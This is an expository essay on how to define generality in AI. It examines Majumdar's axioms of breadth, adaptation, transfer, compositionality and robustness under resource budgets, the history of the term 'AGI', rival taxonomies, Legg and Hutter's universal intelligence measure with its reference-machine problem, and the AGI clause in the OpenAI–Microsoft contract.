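# Generality as a composite of breadth, adaptation, transfer, robustness and resource limits

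## What it means to call a system general

In artificial intelligence (AI), a general system is one that can handle many kinds of work rather than a single kind. People call a chatbot that drafts letters, fixes code and explains tax forms more general than a program that only plays chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, though researchers dispute nearly every part of that definition.

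In *The Relativity of AGI*, a mathematical paper on how to define AGI, Majumdar (2026) calls generality "not a primitive concept but a composite one", made up of breadth, adaptation, transfer, robustness and resource constraints. Ordinary usage instead treats generality as a single property that a system has or lacks, or has to some degree.

### A hundred jobs in an office

Suppose an office gives a software assistant a hundred different jobs, such as paying supplier invoices, booking the sales team's travel, taking minutes and answering an angry customer. Each job is a task. Majumdar defines a task as a pair, which here consists of the situation the assistant works in (the inbox, the ledger, the supplier who takes three days to reply) and a rule for scoring the result. Writing the same letter therefore counts as two tasks if it is scored once for speed and once for legal accuracy. The hundred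 jobs together form the task family, the set of tasks over which someone claims the system is general.

Performance is the assistant's score on a task, from 0 to 1, averaged over repeated tries if the results vary. The office must choose a threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as success, and a tolerance, which is the largest share of tasks the assistant may fail. For example, it might choose a threshold of 0.7 and a tolerance of 10%.

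That 10% also depends on a third choice, the task distribution, which is a rule for how likely each task in the family is to come up in a test. Suppose the assistant passes only forty of the hundred jobs, but those forty make up 92% of the requests that reach the desk. If the tester takes requests as they arrive, the assistant will fail 8% of the time, which is within the tolerance, but if every job has an equal chance of being tested, the same assistant will fail 60% of the time.

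The last component is the resource budget, which limits the compute, memory, samples (such as practice examples), time, and calls to outside tools (such as a search engine) that the assistant may use.

### The five parts, and how they come apart

Breadth means adequate performance on a large share of varied tasks. An assistant could have breadth if a programmer wrote a hundred separate scripts for it, one for each job, and ninety-five of them worked. But it could not do a hundred-and-first job, however many examples the staff showed it, and its invoice script would stop working if someone renamed a column in the ledger.

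Adaptation means reaching adequate performance on a new task after limited experience of that task. It can occur without transfer, which means doing better on new tasks because of experience with other tasks. For example, an assistant might fail all hundred jobs at first but pass any one of them after twenty corrected attempts. If it wipes its memory between jobs, it needs twenty attempts on the sixtieth job, just as it did on the first.

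Transfer is a difference between two scores, so high transfer does not imply good performance. An assistant that scores 0.2 on an unfamiliar job when new, and 0.4 after working through fifty other jobs, has transferred a good deal but still fails the job.

A system can also be robust without performing well. Robustness means keeping most of one's performance when someone alters a task in specified ways, such as misspelling a request, changing the template or dictating a note with traffic in the background. A poor assistant that scores 0.3 on every task is perfectly robust to rewording if it still scores 0.3 when the wording changes.

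Resource limits differ from the other four properties because they change what claims about those properties mean. Staying within a budget has no value by itself, since an assistant that immediately returns a blank page can stay within any budget. But passing ninety-five jobs at a minute of computing each is a different claim from passing them at a week each. Majumdar's formal definition attaches the budget to every condition and replaces resource limits in the list with compositionality. A system has compositionality if it can handle a combination of two tasks that it can handle separately, using only moderate extra resources. An assistant that can book flights and read visa rules, but fails to plan a trip that requires both, lacks compositionality.

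### One word for several things

A primitive concept is one that a theory uses without breaking it down, such as "point" in school geometry. A composite concept is one that a theory explains through its parts, as a doctor might explain "fit" through stamina, strength and a healthy heart.

Majumdar argues for the composite view by rejecting three definitions of AGI. "Human-level intelligence" fails because nobody has specified which humans, on which tasks, with which tools. "Can solve any problem" fails because some problems have no general method of solution. "Can learn anything" fails because all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. These objections are fair, but they show that a claim of generality must specify a task family, a distribution and a budget, not that generality has parts. A single number, such as average performance over a named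 distribution under a named budget, would meet all three objections, and Majumdar's own paper gives one, so the composite view needs a different argument.

It also matters what kind of composite is meant. A conjunctive composite holds only if every part reaches its own threshold. A driving licence is an example, because a high mark in the theory test can't make up for poor eyesight. In a compensatory composite, such as a decathlon total, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. The symptoms of influenza, such as fever, cough and aching joints, tend to occur together because the illness causes them, but the illness is not their sum. A hidden cause of this sort is called a latent factor, an unobserved variable that researchers posit to explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

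Suppose two assistants take tests of breadth, adaptation, transfer and robustness, and the pass mark on each is 0.6. Assistant A scores 0.95 on everything except robustness, where it scores 0.35. Assistant B scores 0.7 on all four. On the conjunctive reading, which requires a pass on every test, B is general and A is not. On the compensatory reading, which lets high scores offset low ones, A is more general, with an average of 0.8 against B's 0.7. Someone who believes that a single latent factor underlies all four scores would wonder whether the robustness test measures the right thing, or whether the factor exists.

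The readings also differ on whether fixing one weakness makes a system more general. Suppose engineers train A on misspelt requests until its robustness score reaches 0.65. Its average rises slightly, and it now passes the conjunctive test, which it failed before. But if a latent factor lies behind the scores, the training may have raised the robustness score without improving that factor.

Management researchers have already worked out much of this for concepts such as job satisfaction. In *Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs*, Law, Wong and Mobley (1998) distinguished three kinds of concept: latent concepts, which lie deeper than their dimensions; aggregate concepts, which are an algebraic function of their dimensions; and profile concepts, which consist in a pattern across their dimensions. Conjunctive and compensatory composites are both aggregate concepts, computed roughly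 as the minimum and the average of their dimensions, respectively. A profile need not yield a total. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) warn that many researchers automatically assume that several measures reflect one latent variable, when the measures might instead make up the concept, or draw on mental processes that only partly overlap.

The same division appears in work on AI. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) start by defining generality as expected performance across a distribution of tasks. Because this is an average, strengths can offset weaknesses. They contrast this definition with "realism", the belief that some latent property explains the performance. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains across all three sports succeeds, while the one who looks for an underlying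 "athletic intelligence" fails. They say this is because no finite set of hidden numbers can capture the sports' conflicting demands.

That last step does not follow from their definitions, which allow the hidden property to be any finite list of numbers. A robot's scores in the three sports are already such a list, and they reproduce its performance exactly. Realism in this loose form can therefore always accommodate three sports, which makes it uninformative. Positing a latent factor is informative only when the factor is much smaller than the data, as when one number accounts for performance in a hundred jobs.

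### How "general" came into the field

The word "general" arrived with a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented in Paris in June 1959. The program compared the object it had with the object it needed, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. In their paper, which Computers and Automation (1959) printed that July, they explained that they called GPS general because it kept its problem-solving rules separate from any subject matter and could use the same rules on different subjects. Their examples were symbolic logic and trigonometric identities. A programmer still had to supply the definitions for each subject.

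John McCarthy, another founder of the field, credited GPS with being the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the particular domain, but judged it a failure as a general problem solver because most problems and most knowledge do not come as rules for transforming expressions. He wrote this in "Generality in Artificial Intelligence" (*Communications of the ACM*, 1987), his second attempt, in 1986, at a 1971 Turing Award lecture of the same title that he never published. He found the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom he named was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the program from the start.

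In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the working title "Real AI" when Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997. Goertzel liked that it echoed the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he thought "general" was a problematic word because no real system will ever be totally general.

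*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd definitions, about half of them from psychologists. The definitions differ on whether intelligence has parts. Anne Anastasi calls it "a composite of several functions", while Arthur Jensen calls it a general factor running through all types of performance. Pei Wang includes resource limits, defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter themselves define it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave learning and adaptation implicit, arguing that a system needs them to succeed so widely.

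### The word in 2026

Current definitions still tend to combine several properties under one word. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, names "generality itself" as the distinguishing property and defines it as acquiring new skills efficiently, reasoning about unfamiliar situations and carrying knowledge from one setting to another. This definition includes adaptation and transfer but not robustness, at least by name, and it refers to resource limits only through the word "efficiently". Fortune (2026) describes a numerical approach from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, a score of 57%. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) compares AGI to a Rorschach test and defines it as a system that adapts at least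 as generally as a human scientist, taking into account both the data and the energy it needs.

Many people now also use AGI to mean superhuman ability, which is different from generality. After OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser distinguished the two in a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sees the first large language models as the reverse, barely articulate but general. He holds that AGI came with language, since there is no fixed limit to what one can ask such a model. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query.

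Both men could be right about the same machine. Agüera y Arcas is talking mostly about breadth, and Bach about how much data and computing the machine needs to achieve that breadth.

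## Generality as a set of conditions that must all hold

Restricting a one-sentence definition of AGI to problems of a certain kind, in reply to Majumdar's objections, makes it too easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator would qualify, because it can solve any sum that fits on its display. A claim about learning needs limits too, because a learner can't go beyond the examples it has seen unless it expects some patterns more than others. Someone who expects tomorrow's weather to resemble today's, for example, will predict well in a settled climate but badly in one where the weather changes sharply every day.

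Naming the tasks and the budget would settle all this without dividing generality into parts. Majumdar makes a better case for the parts in passing, when he notes what some of his axioms (the conditions a system must satisfy) exclude. Breadth excludes specialists, for instance, and transfer excludes what he calls a "bag of independent skills". This is an argument from counterexamples, because if one condition were removed, some system that hardly anyone would call general would qualify. The argument is only as good as the individual conditions, so they are worth reading closely.

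### The five core conditions

Majumdar writes the claim that a system is general as

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here $A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ the task family, $\mu$ the task distribution, $\Pi$ the scoring rule and $B$ the resource budget. The claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies everything to the right of the bar. In the formulas below, $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from $\mu$, and $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ is the system's score on it within the budget. $\mathbb{P}$ is probability and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Most conditions have their own threshold $\theta$ and tolerance $\delta$.

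Breadth (G1) is the simplest:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta_{\rm br}\big) \ge 1 - \delta_{\rm br}$$

The system must have a high enough chance of reaching the threshold on a randomly chosen task. With a hundred equally likely tasks and a tolerance of 10%, it must reach the threshold on at least ninety.

Adaptation, which Majumdar calls adaptivity (G2), has almost the same form:

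$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A^{(N_{\rm ad})}; B) \ge \theta_{\rm ad}\big) \ge 1 - \delta_{\rm ad}$$

The symbol $A^{(N_{\rm ad})}$ is the system after $N_{\rm ad}$ rounds of practice on a task. For most tasks, that much practice must bring the system up to the threshold. The learning has to happen inside the system, so it doesn't count if an engineer rewrites the code between attempts.

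Transfer (G3) compares two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\Pi(\tau, A_{\rm pre}; B)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\Pi(\tau, A_{\rm scratch}; B)\big] + \theta_{\rm tr}$$

$A_{\rm pre}$ has worked through a fixed number of tasks from the same distribution, and $A_{\rm scratch}$ is the same kind of system without that experience. $A_{\rm pre}$ must outperform $A_{\rm scratch}$ on fresh tasks by at least $\theta_{\rm tr}$.

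Compositionality (G4) concerns pairs of tasks. For two tasks that the tester draws independently, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}\big(A \text{ passes } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \text{ but fails } \tau_1 \oplus \tau_2\big) \le \delta_{\rm cp}$$

Here $\tau_1 \oplus \tau_2$ is the combination of the two tasks, and passing means scoring at least $\theta_{\rm cp}$. The system has a budget of $B$ for each single task and a larger budget, $\Gamma_{\rm cp}(B)$, for the combination. Majumdar limits how fast the larger budget may grow, because otherwise a system could handle combinations by brute force, using rapidly increasing resources.

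Robustness (G5) must hold for every alteration $\Delta$ on a list that the tester draws up beforehand:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) - \Pi(\Delta(\tau), A; B) > \varepsilon_{\rm rb}\big) \le \delta_{\rm rb}$$

After the alteration, most tasks must lose no more than $\varepsilon_{\rm rb}$ of their original score.

Majumdar then adds four "extension axioms", which are also required. Autonomy means succeeding when given a high-level goal instead of a ready-made task. Tool use means that access to tools such as search or code execution raises the system's average score by a set amount. Calibration means that the system's reported confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The last condition is keeping to constraints, such as safety rules, on all but a small share of tasks.

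Resource limits have no axiom of their own because the budget $B$ appears in every core condition. $B$ is a tuple, or list, of separate limits, so a system can exceed its memory limit even if it finishes early. Practice rounds count against the budget, as do any exchanges the system needs to clarify a goal. But Majumdar sets no such limit on the earlier tasks in the transfer condition, so a system could work through a million of them before the budget applies.

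### A hundred tasks, worked through

This example uses a family of 100 equally likely office tasks, with a pass threshold of 0.7 and a tolerance of 10% wherever the formulas use one. The required gain from transfer is 0.05, and the permitted loss from rewording is 0.1. We assume the system already meets the four extension axioms.

| Condition | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Pass at least 90 tasks | 92 | Yes |
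| Adaptation | Pass at least 90 tasks after ten corrected attempts at each | 95 | Yes |
| Transfer | Gain at least 0.05 on average from earlier tasks | 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07 | Yes |
| Compositionality | Pass both tasks but fail the combination in at most 10% of pairs | 7% | Yes |
| Robustness | Lose more than 0.1 on at most 10 tasks after rewording | 12 | No |

The system fails only the robustness condition, by two tasks, but it isn't general because every condition must hold. It would count as general if engineers trained it until rewording lowered its performance on only ten tasks. It would also count as general, without any change to the system itself, if the tester raised the tolerance to 12% or removed rewording from the list of alterations.

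If halving the compute reduces the number of passes from 92 to 85 and leaves the other results unchanged, the system also fails on breadth, even though its code is the same.

The robustness figure also differs slightly from what an office would care about, because it counts the tasks whose scores drop too far after rewording, not the tasks the system then fails. A drop from 0.98 to 0.85 counts against the system even though 0.85 is still a comfortable pass, while a drop from 0.72 to 0.65 doesn't count even though the system now fails the task. The system could still pass all twelve of the tasks that counted against it after rewording.

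A system can meet every condition and still have trouble on more than 10% of the tasks, because each condition has its own tolerance. Suppose the engineers reduce the number of tasks that suffer from rewording from twelve to ten. The system still fails eight tasks outright, and those eight may not overlap with the ten. If they don't, the system counts as general but gives the office some kind of trouble on eighteen tasks out of a hundred.

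### Where the conditions overlap

To show that a condition adds something, we need a possible system that meets all the others but fails that one. The example provides one for robustness, but some of the other conditions add less than they seem to.

Adaptation is the clearest case, because a system that can't learn can still meet the condition as written. Suppose an assistant consists of a hundred fixed scripts, and ninety-five of them work. It still passes ninety-five jobs after ten corrected attempts at each, which is enough because the formula covers only the score after practice, not whether practice helped. Whenever adaptation has the same threshold and tolerance as breadth, any system that meets the breadth condition also meets the adaptation condition, as long as practice doesn't make it worse.

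A tester could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for adaptation, or by counting only the tasks that the system fails at first. The second method would give a poor result for the system in the worked example, even though it easily passed the adaptation test. It went from 92 passes to 95, so it learned only three of the eight tasks it had failed.

Compositionality only restricts pairs of tasks that the system can do separately, so a system that can do very little can hardly violate it. For example, a system that passes 30 out of 100 tasks will pass both tasks in a random pair only 9% of the time. Even if it fails every combination of tasks it can do separately, it violates compositionality for only 9% of all pairs, which is within a tolerance of 10%.

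The autonomy condition is equivalent to the breadth condition if people's goals lead to the same mix of tasks that the tester was already using. The second half of the condition on constraints also follows from the other requirements. Majumdar adds it so that a system can't perform well by breaking the rules. It requires the system to succeed without a violation on a share of at least $1 - \delta_{\rm br} - \delta_C$ of tasks, where $\delta_C$ is the tolerance for violations. But if a system fails at most 10% of tasks and breaks a rule on at most 5%, for example, it must already succeed without a violation on at least 85%.

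A redundant condition doesn't make the definition wrong, because the definition picks out the same systems with or without it. But it weakens the claim that generality *consists* of these particular parts.

The transfer and tool use requirements have the opposite problem, because they can exclude a system for performing too well. Scores stop at 1, so a system that averages 0.97 without earlier experience can't gain another 0.05 from it, and a system that averages 0.97 without tools can't gain another 0.05 from using them. On Majumdar's axioms neither system is general, while a weaker one with room to improve might be. It may well be true that no real system starts out that good on a rich enough task family, but then the requirements describe how general systems will probably come about rather than what makes them general.

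### Other lists of parts

In 2016, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argued in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that most tests of intelligent systems measure them at a single point in time, even though adaptive systems are meant to change. They wanted tests of how fast a system learns, how well it retains and transfers knowledge, and how sensitive it is to interference, which includes losing an old skill while learning a new one.

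Majumdar's list omits retention and interference. An assistant could meet all nine of his conditions with a hundred jobs, then learn one more and lose the ability to do half of the original hundred. His adaptation condition tests each task after practice on that task, but doesn't test how the practice affected performance on the others. For anyone who plans to keep using a system, this omission is a more serious problem than any of the overlaps.

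Bieger and colleagues also give several ways to measure transfer, which can give different results. Suppose an assistant needs 20 hours of training to learn payroll from nothing, but only 8 if it has first spent 15 hours on expense claims. A measure that counts only the payroll training shows a saving of 12 hours, which suggests a lot of transfer. A measure that also counts the expense-claims training gives a total of 23 hours, three more than learning payroll directly. Majumdar's condition is of the first kind.

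Transfer and robustness, two of Majumdar's parts of generality, have nearly the same formula. In both cases the tester trains the system on one set of tasks and tests it on another. The tester measures transfer to see whether the earlier training helped, and robustness to see how performance falls as the new tasks get further from the old ones. So a reworded request can test either one, depending on whether the tester regards it as a new task or an altered version of an old one.

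Bieger and colleagues also include understanding, which they would test by having a system predict a phenomenon, plan how to achieve goals that involve it, explain it, and produce a model that recreates it. They cite image-recognition networks that rivalled people on some tests but were fooled by nonsense images. Majumdar could call that a failure of robustness only if someone had put nonsense images on the list of alterations. A test of understanding is meant to catch problems that nobody anticipated, though Bieger and colleagues concede that it is hard to work out how to run one.

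In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI into four families and finds each incomplete. The first defines AGI by breadth of tasks, which a large enough collection of narrow skills could nearly satisfy. The second defines it by the ability to learn new tasks, but leaves unclear whether prompting a model counts as learning or only retraining does. The third lists capabilities such as planning, memory and language, but the list is never complete. The fourth posits one underlying mechanism, which is usually impossible to compute or too vague to test. Kriuk thinks a working definition would have to combine the families, but doesn't attempt one. Majumdar's axioms are a fair attempt at combining the first two.

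Kriuk names seven problems that any AGI would have to solve, including unfamiliar situations, forgetting, misplaced confidence and unclear instructions, and argues that most of them are failures to adapt without human help. Forgetting, for example, is a failure to adapt to a new task while keeping the old ones. If he were right, several of Majumdar's conditions would be the same condition.

The argument relies on an overly broad meaning of "adapt". Kriuk describes misplaced confidence as a failure "to adapt confidence to competence", but a system can have well-placed confidence without adapting. For example, a fixed formula that forecasts rain from air pressure never learns, yet it might rain 70% of the times the formula gives a 70% chance. Kriuk also admits that combining known ideas in new ways, and learning from little data, don't reduce cleanly to adaptation. And his definition of adaptive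 intelligence is itself a conjunction rather than a single condition, with three requirements that must all hold: the system makes its own decisions, can revise them, and keeps its earlier competence when it does.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, instead lists twenty-three parts. Bakshi, who works at a law firm, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He started with thirty candidates and kept those that met four criteria, including that any general intelligence would need the property and that it doesn't follow from anything else on the list. The final list includes causal reasoning, embodiment, curiosity, passing on culture, and the ability to reason about other people's incentives.

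Bakshi treats general intelligence as the ability to acquire skills in any domain, and counts a property as necessary if a system without it would fall short in some non-trivial class of domains. This criterion is loose enough that one could argue a sense of smell is necessary, since a system without one will struggle to blend perfume or notice a gas leak.

Bakshi's main claim is that none of the twenty-three requirements reduces to another. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about why economics doesn't reduce to physics. Money can be coins, shells or entries in a database, so no physical description picks out all and only the things that are money. Similarly, Bakshi argues that nobody could restate a requirement about incentives as one about how symbols connect to the world. He concludes that no single advance in design can produce AGI, because progress on one requirement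 isn't automatically progress on the rest.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A good night's sleep improves both a driver's reactions and her temper, though neither reduces to the other. One change to an AI system could likewise improve many separate abilities. The same confusion affects one of Bakshi's tests. He predicts that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't carry over to causal reasoning, and would accept a strong correlation between the two across families of models as evidence against his view. But a correlation would only show that the two improve together, which distinct abilities can also do.

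He acknowledges that the list isn't closed and that some items may later prove reducible. The twenty-three items form 253 pairs, and he argues individually for the independence of fewer than a dozen. He also required items to be independent to be included, so it is unsurprising that the listed items are.

### Who chooses the parts and sets the thresholds

These lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Majumdar's conditions concern results, so a system without a body could meet all of them if the task family contained no physical work. Bakshi asks what a system would have to be like to get such results in every domain. Bieger and colleagues doubt that a single list could serve everyone, since a developer wants to find weaknesses to fix, a user wants to know whether the system will do the job, and an adversary wants to know how to beat it.

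*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the same point a political one. It calls AGI a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which leaves out work that nobody pays for. Definitions also differ on physical tasks. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while the well-known Levels of AGI framework excludes physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to people presenting such choices as technical matters, because they think the public should have a say. They don't think the choices themselves are mistakes.

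Majumdar's notation makes the tester's choices explicit by requiring them to write down the task family, the distribution, the list of alterations, and several thresholds and tolerances. A hospital might allow rewording to cause failures on one task in a thousand, while a games studio might allow one in five. The mathematics works with either tolerance and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

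OpenAI and Microsoft had to deal with this in a contract. Under revised terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected the wording of successive announcements, also quotes a term that gave Microsoft rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A great deal of money therefore depended on where the panel set the threshold.

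In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same. Two months later they rewrote the deal, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The licence and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now have fixed end dates, with the licence running through 2032 and the payments through 2030.

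## Generality as one quantity from which the parts follow

Someone could accept all of Majumdar's conditions and still think they describe aspects of a single quantity. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without dividing it into parts. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this definition into a formula that gives each system a single number, and argued that a system with a very high number would have to be powerful and flexible. If they are right, a tester who knew the number wouldn't need separate conditions for breadth, adaptation and the rest.

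### A sum over every computable environment

The formula involves an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. An environment includes both the situation and the scoring, so it is roughly what Majumdar calls a task.

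The universal intelligence of an agent $A$ is

$$\Upsilon(A) = \sum_{\nu \in E} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu(A)$$

$V_\nu(A)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\nu$. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the string.

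There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but someone who answered 58 on an intelligence test would be marked wrong.

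The table below gives invented complexities and scores for three environments. The chess program can only play chess. The table learner records which rewards followed each action. The learner with memory also considers its own last two actions, so it can discover that alternating actions earns reward.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Table learner | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
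| Always press left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate left and right | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.016 | 0.275 | 0.325 |

Legg and Hutter put the same kinds of agent in the same order. They are less sure where a person would rank, since much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses. They suggest people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

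This number already includes several of the parts. Breadth comes from the set of environments, which includes every computable one. Adaptation is included because the agent starts without knowing the rules and must learn them from the rewards, so a slow learner loses reward in the meantime. Robustness is included because an altered environment is another environment in the sum. In Legg and Hutter's example, Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

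Legg and Hutter's measure mostly leaves out transfer. The agent enters each environment with no memory of the others, so experience of one task can help with another only if a single larger environment contains both. Legg and Hutter say some practical tests would have to reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't "cheat" by learning how the tester generates them.

The measure places no limit on computing. The environment waits for the agent's move, so an agent that thinks for a thousand years scores the same as one that makes the same move in a second. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI. No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov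 complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

A fairly high total doesn't guarantee breadth either. In the example above, an agent that does perfectly in the first environment and gets nothing in the other two scores 0.25, while an agent that gets 0.6 in all three scores only 0.234. Universal intelligence is therefore a compensatory composite, and only totals near the maximum (0.391 in this example) require success in every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score in the full sum, even though almost all environments are more complex.

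Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much early rewards should count compared with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for eighty rounds of exploration and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead, with about 90 to the other's 36, but after 1,000 it has fallen behind. They didn't want their definition to depend on a parameter for patience, so they capped the total reward in each environment at 1, which means that each environment's rewards determine how much timing matters there. This removes the parameter from the formula, but which agent scores higher still depends on how much weight goes to environments that favor early rewards and how much to those that favor late ones.

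### The choice of reference machine

Those weights depend on a programming language, because the shortest program for chess is longer in some languages than in others. Legg and Hutter specify the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose a different machine has a very short instruction for chess, so that chess has a complexity of 1 bit, while the other two environments need 4 and 5 bits. The totals are then 0.5 for the chess program, 0.081 for the learner with memory and 0.069 for the table learner. The chess program moves from last place to first, although the agents are the same.

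A well-known theorem shows that changing the machine can change complexities by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But in this example, a change of only five bits in the complexity of chess multiplies its weight by 32.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of weighting can drastically change an agent's score. One construction adds an environment where the first action that AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. All other computable environments still have some weight, so the new weighting and the old one are equally legitimate under the formal definition. The paper also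 shows that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Bennett cites this as showing that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. The general result is slightly weaker, since it only brings a computable agent arbitrarily close to the top score. The agent can tie for the top score if only a finite number of steps count, because there is then a machine on which every agent gets the same score.

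Legg and Hutter had seen the problem in 2007, but expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also said that the order of their simple examples wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They didn't prove either claim, and it is hard to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter agree that their own rigged machines are not, but report that the one notable attempt to identify natural machines, by Markus Müller, failed. Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily each can simulate the others, and found that none exists.

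Another reply is to allow only machines that can simulate some ordinary machine, and be simulated by it, with short translation programs. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the ordinary machine. The restriction also may not exclude much. In another of their constructions, the machine's weighting makes AIXI follow a fixed course of behaviour unless it expects that course to earn less than a small threshold. If the threshold is a thousandth of the possible reward, about ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on this one. The translation in the other direction can also be short if the fixed behaviour is simple.

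A better defence is that Majumdar's tester must also choose a task distribution, and a perverse choice would make a useless system look general. But a task distribution is easier to dispute than a reference machine. People can read a list of office tasks and their frequencies and object that payroll gets too much weight, while nobody can calculate how the choice of reference machine affects an infinite sum.

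The weights can't simply be left out, because the ranking of agents depends on them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without weights, the obvious way to compare two agents is to see whether one does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way when the comparison includes every computable environment. For any agent, some environment rewards it for acting as it does at the point where its behaviour differs from its rival's.

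Bennett thinks Legg and Hutter make a more basic mistake by treating intelligence as a property of software alone. What a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment it acts in, so he wants to assess the software, body and environment together. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it doesn't give each system a single score, and it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, if one assistant can do payroll but not travel bookings, and another can do the reverse, neither is more adaptable.

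### Adding the cost of thinking

Goertzel's 2010 definition of "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" keeps the sum but weights environments and goals by how likely a system is to meet them, rather than by their simplicity. It also divides the system's achievement by the resources it uses. An assistant that scores 0.9 using three units of computing gets 0.3, while one that scores 0.6 using one unit gets 0.6.

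This builds resource limits into the number, but it requires a fixed exchange rate between resource use and quality. An assistant that scores only 0.1 but uses a hundredth of a unit gets 10, far ahead of both. Goertzel's ratio can therefore rank bad work above good work if the bad work uses very few resources. The ratio also needs a common unit for memory, time and energy, and the choice of unit can change the ranking. Majumdar's budget is a ceiling, so an office can first decide how much it can use and then look at the quality.

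Legg and Hutter argue against including resources. If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, they say, there is no need to mention them. If those limits are avoidable, it would be wrong to call an enormously capable machine unintelligent because it used a lot of computing. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

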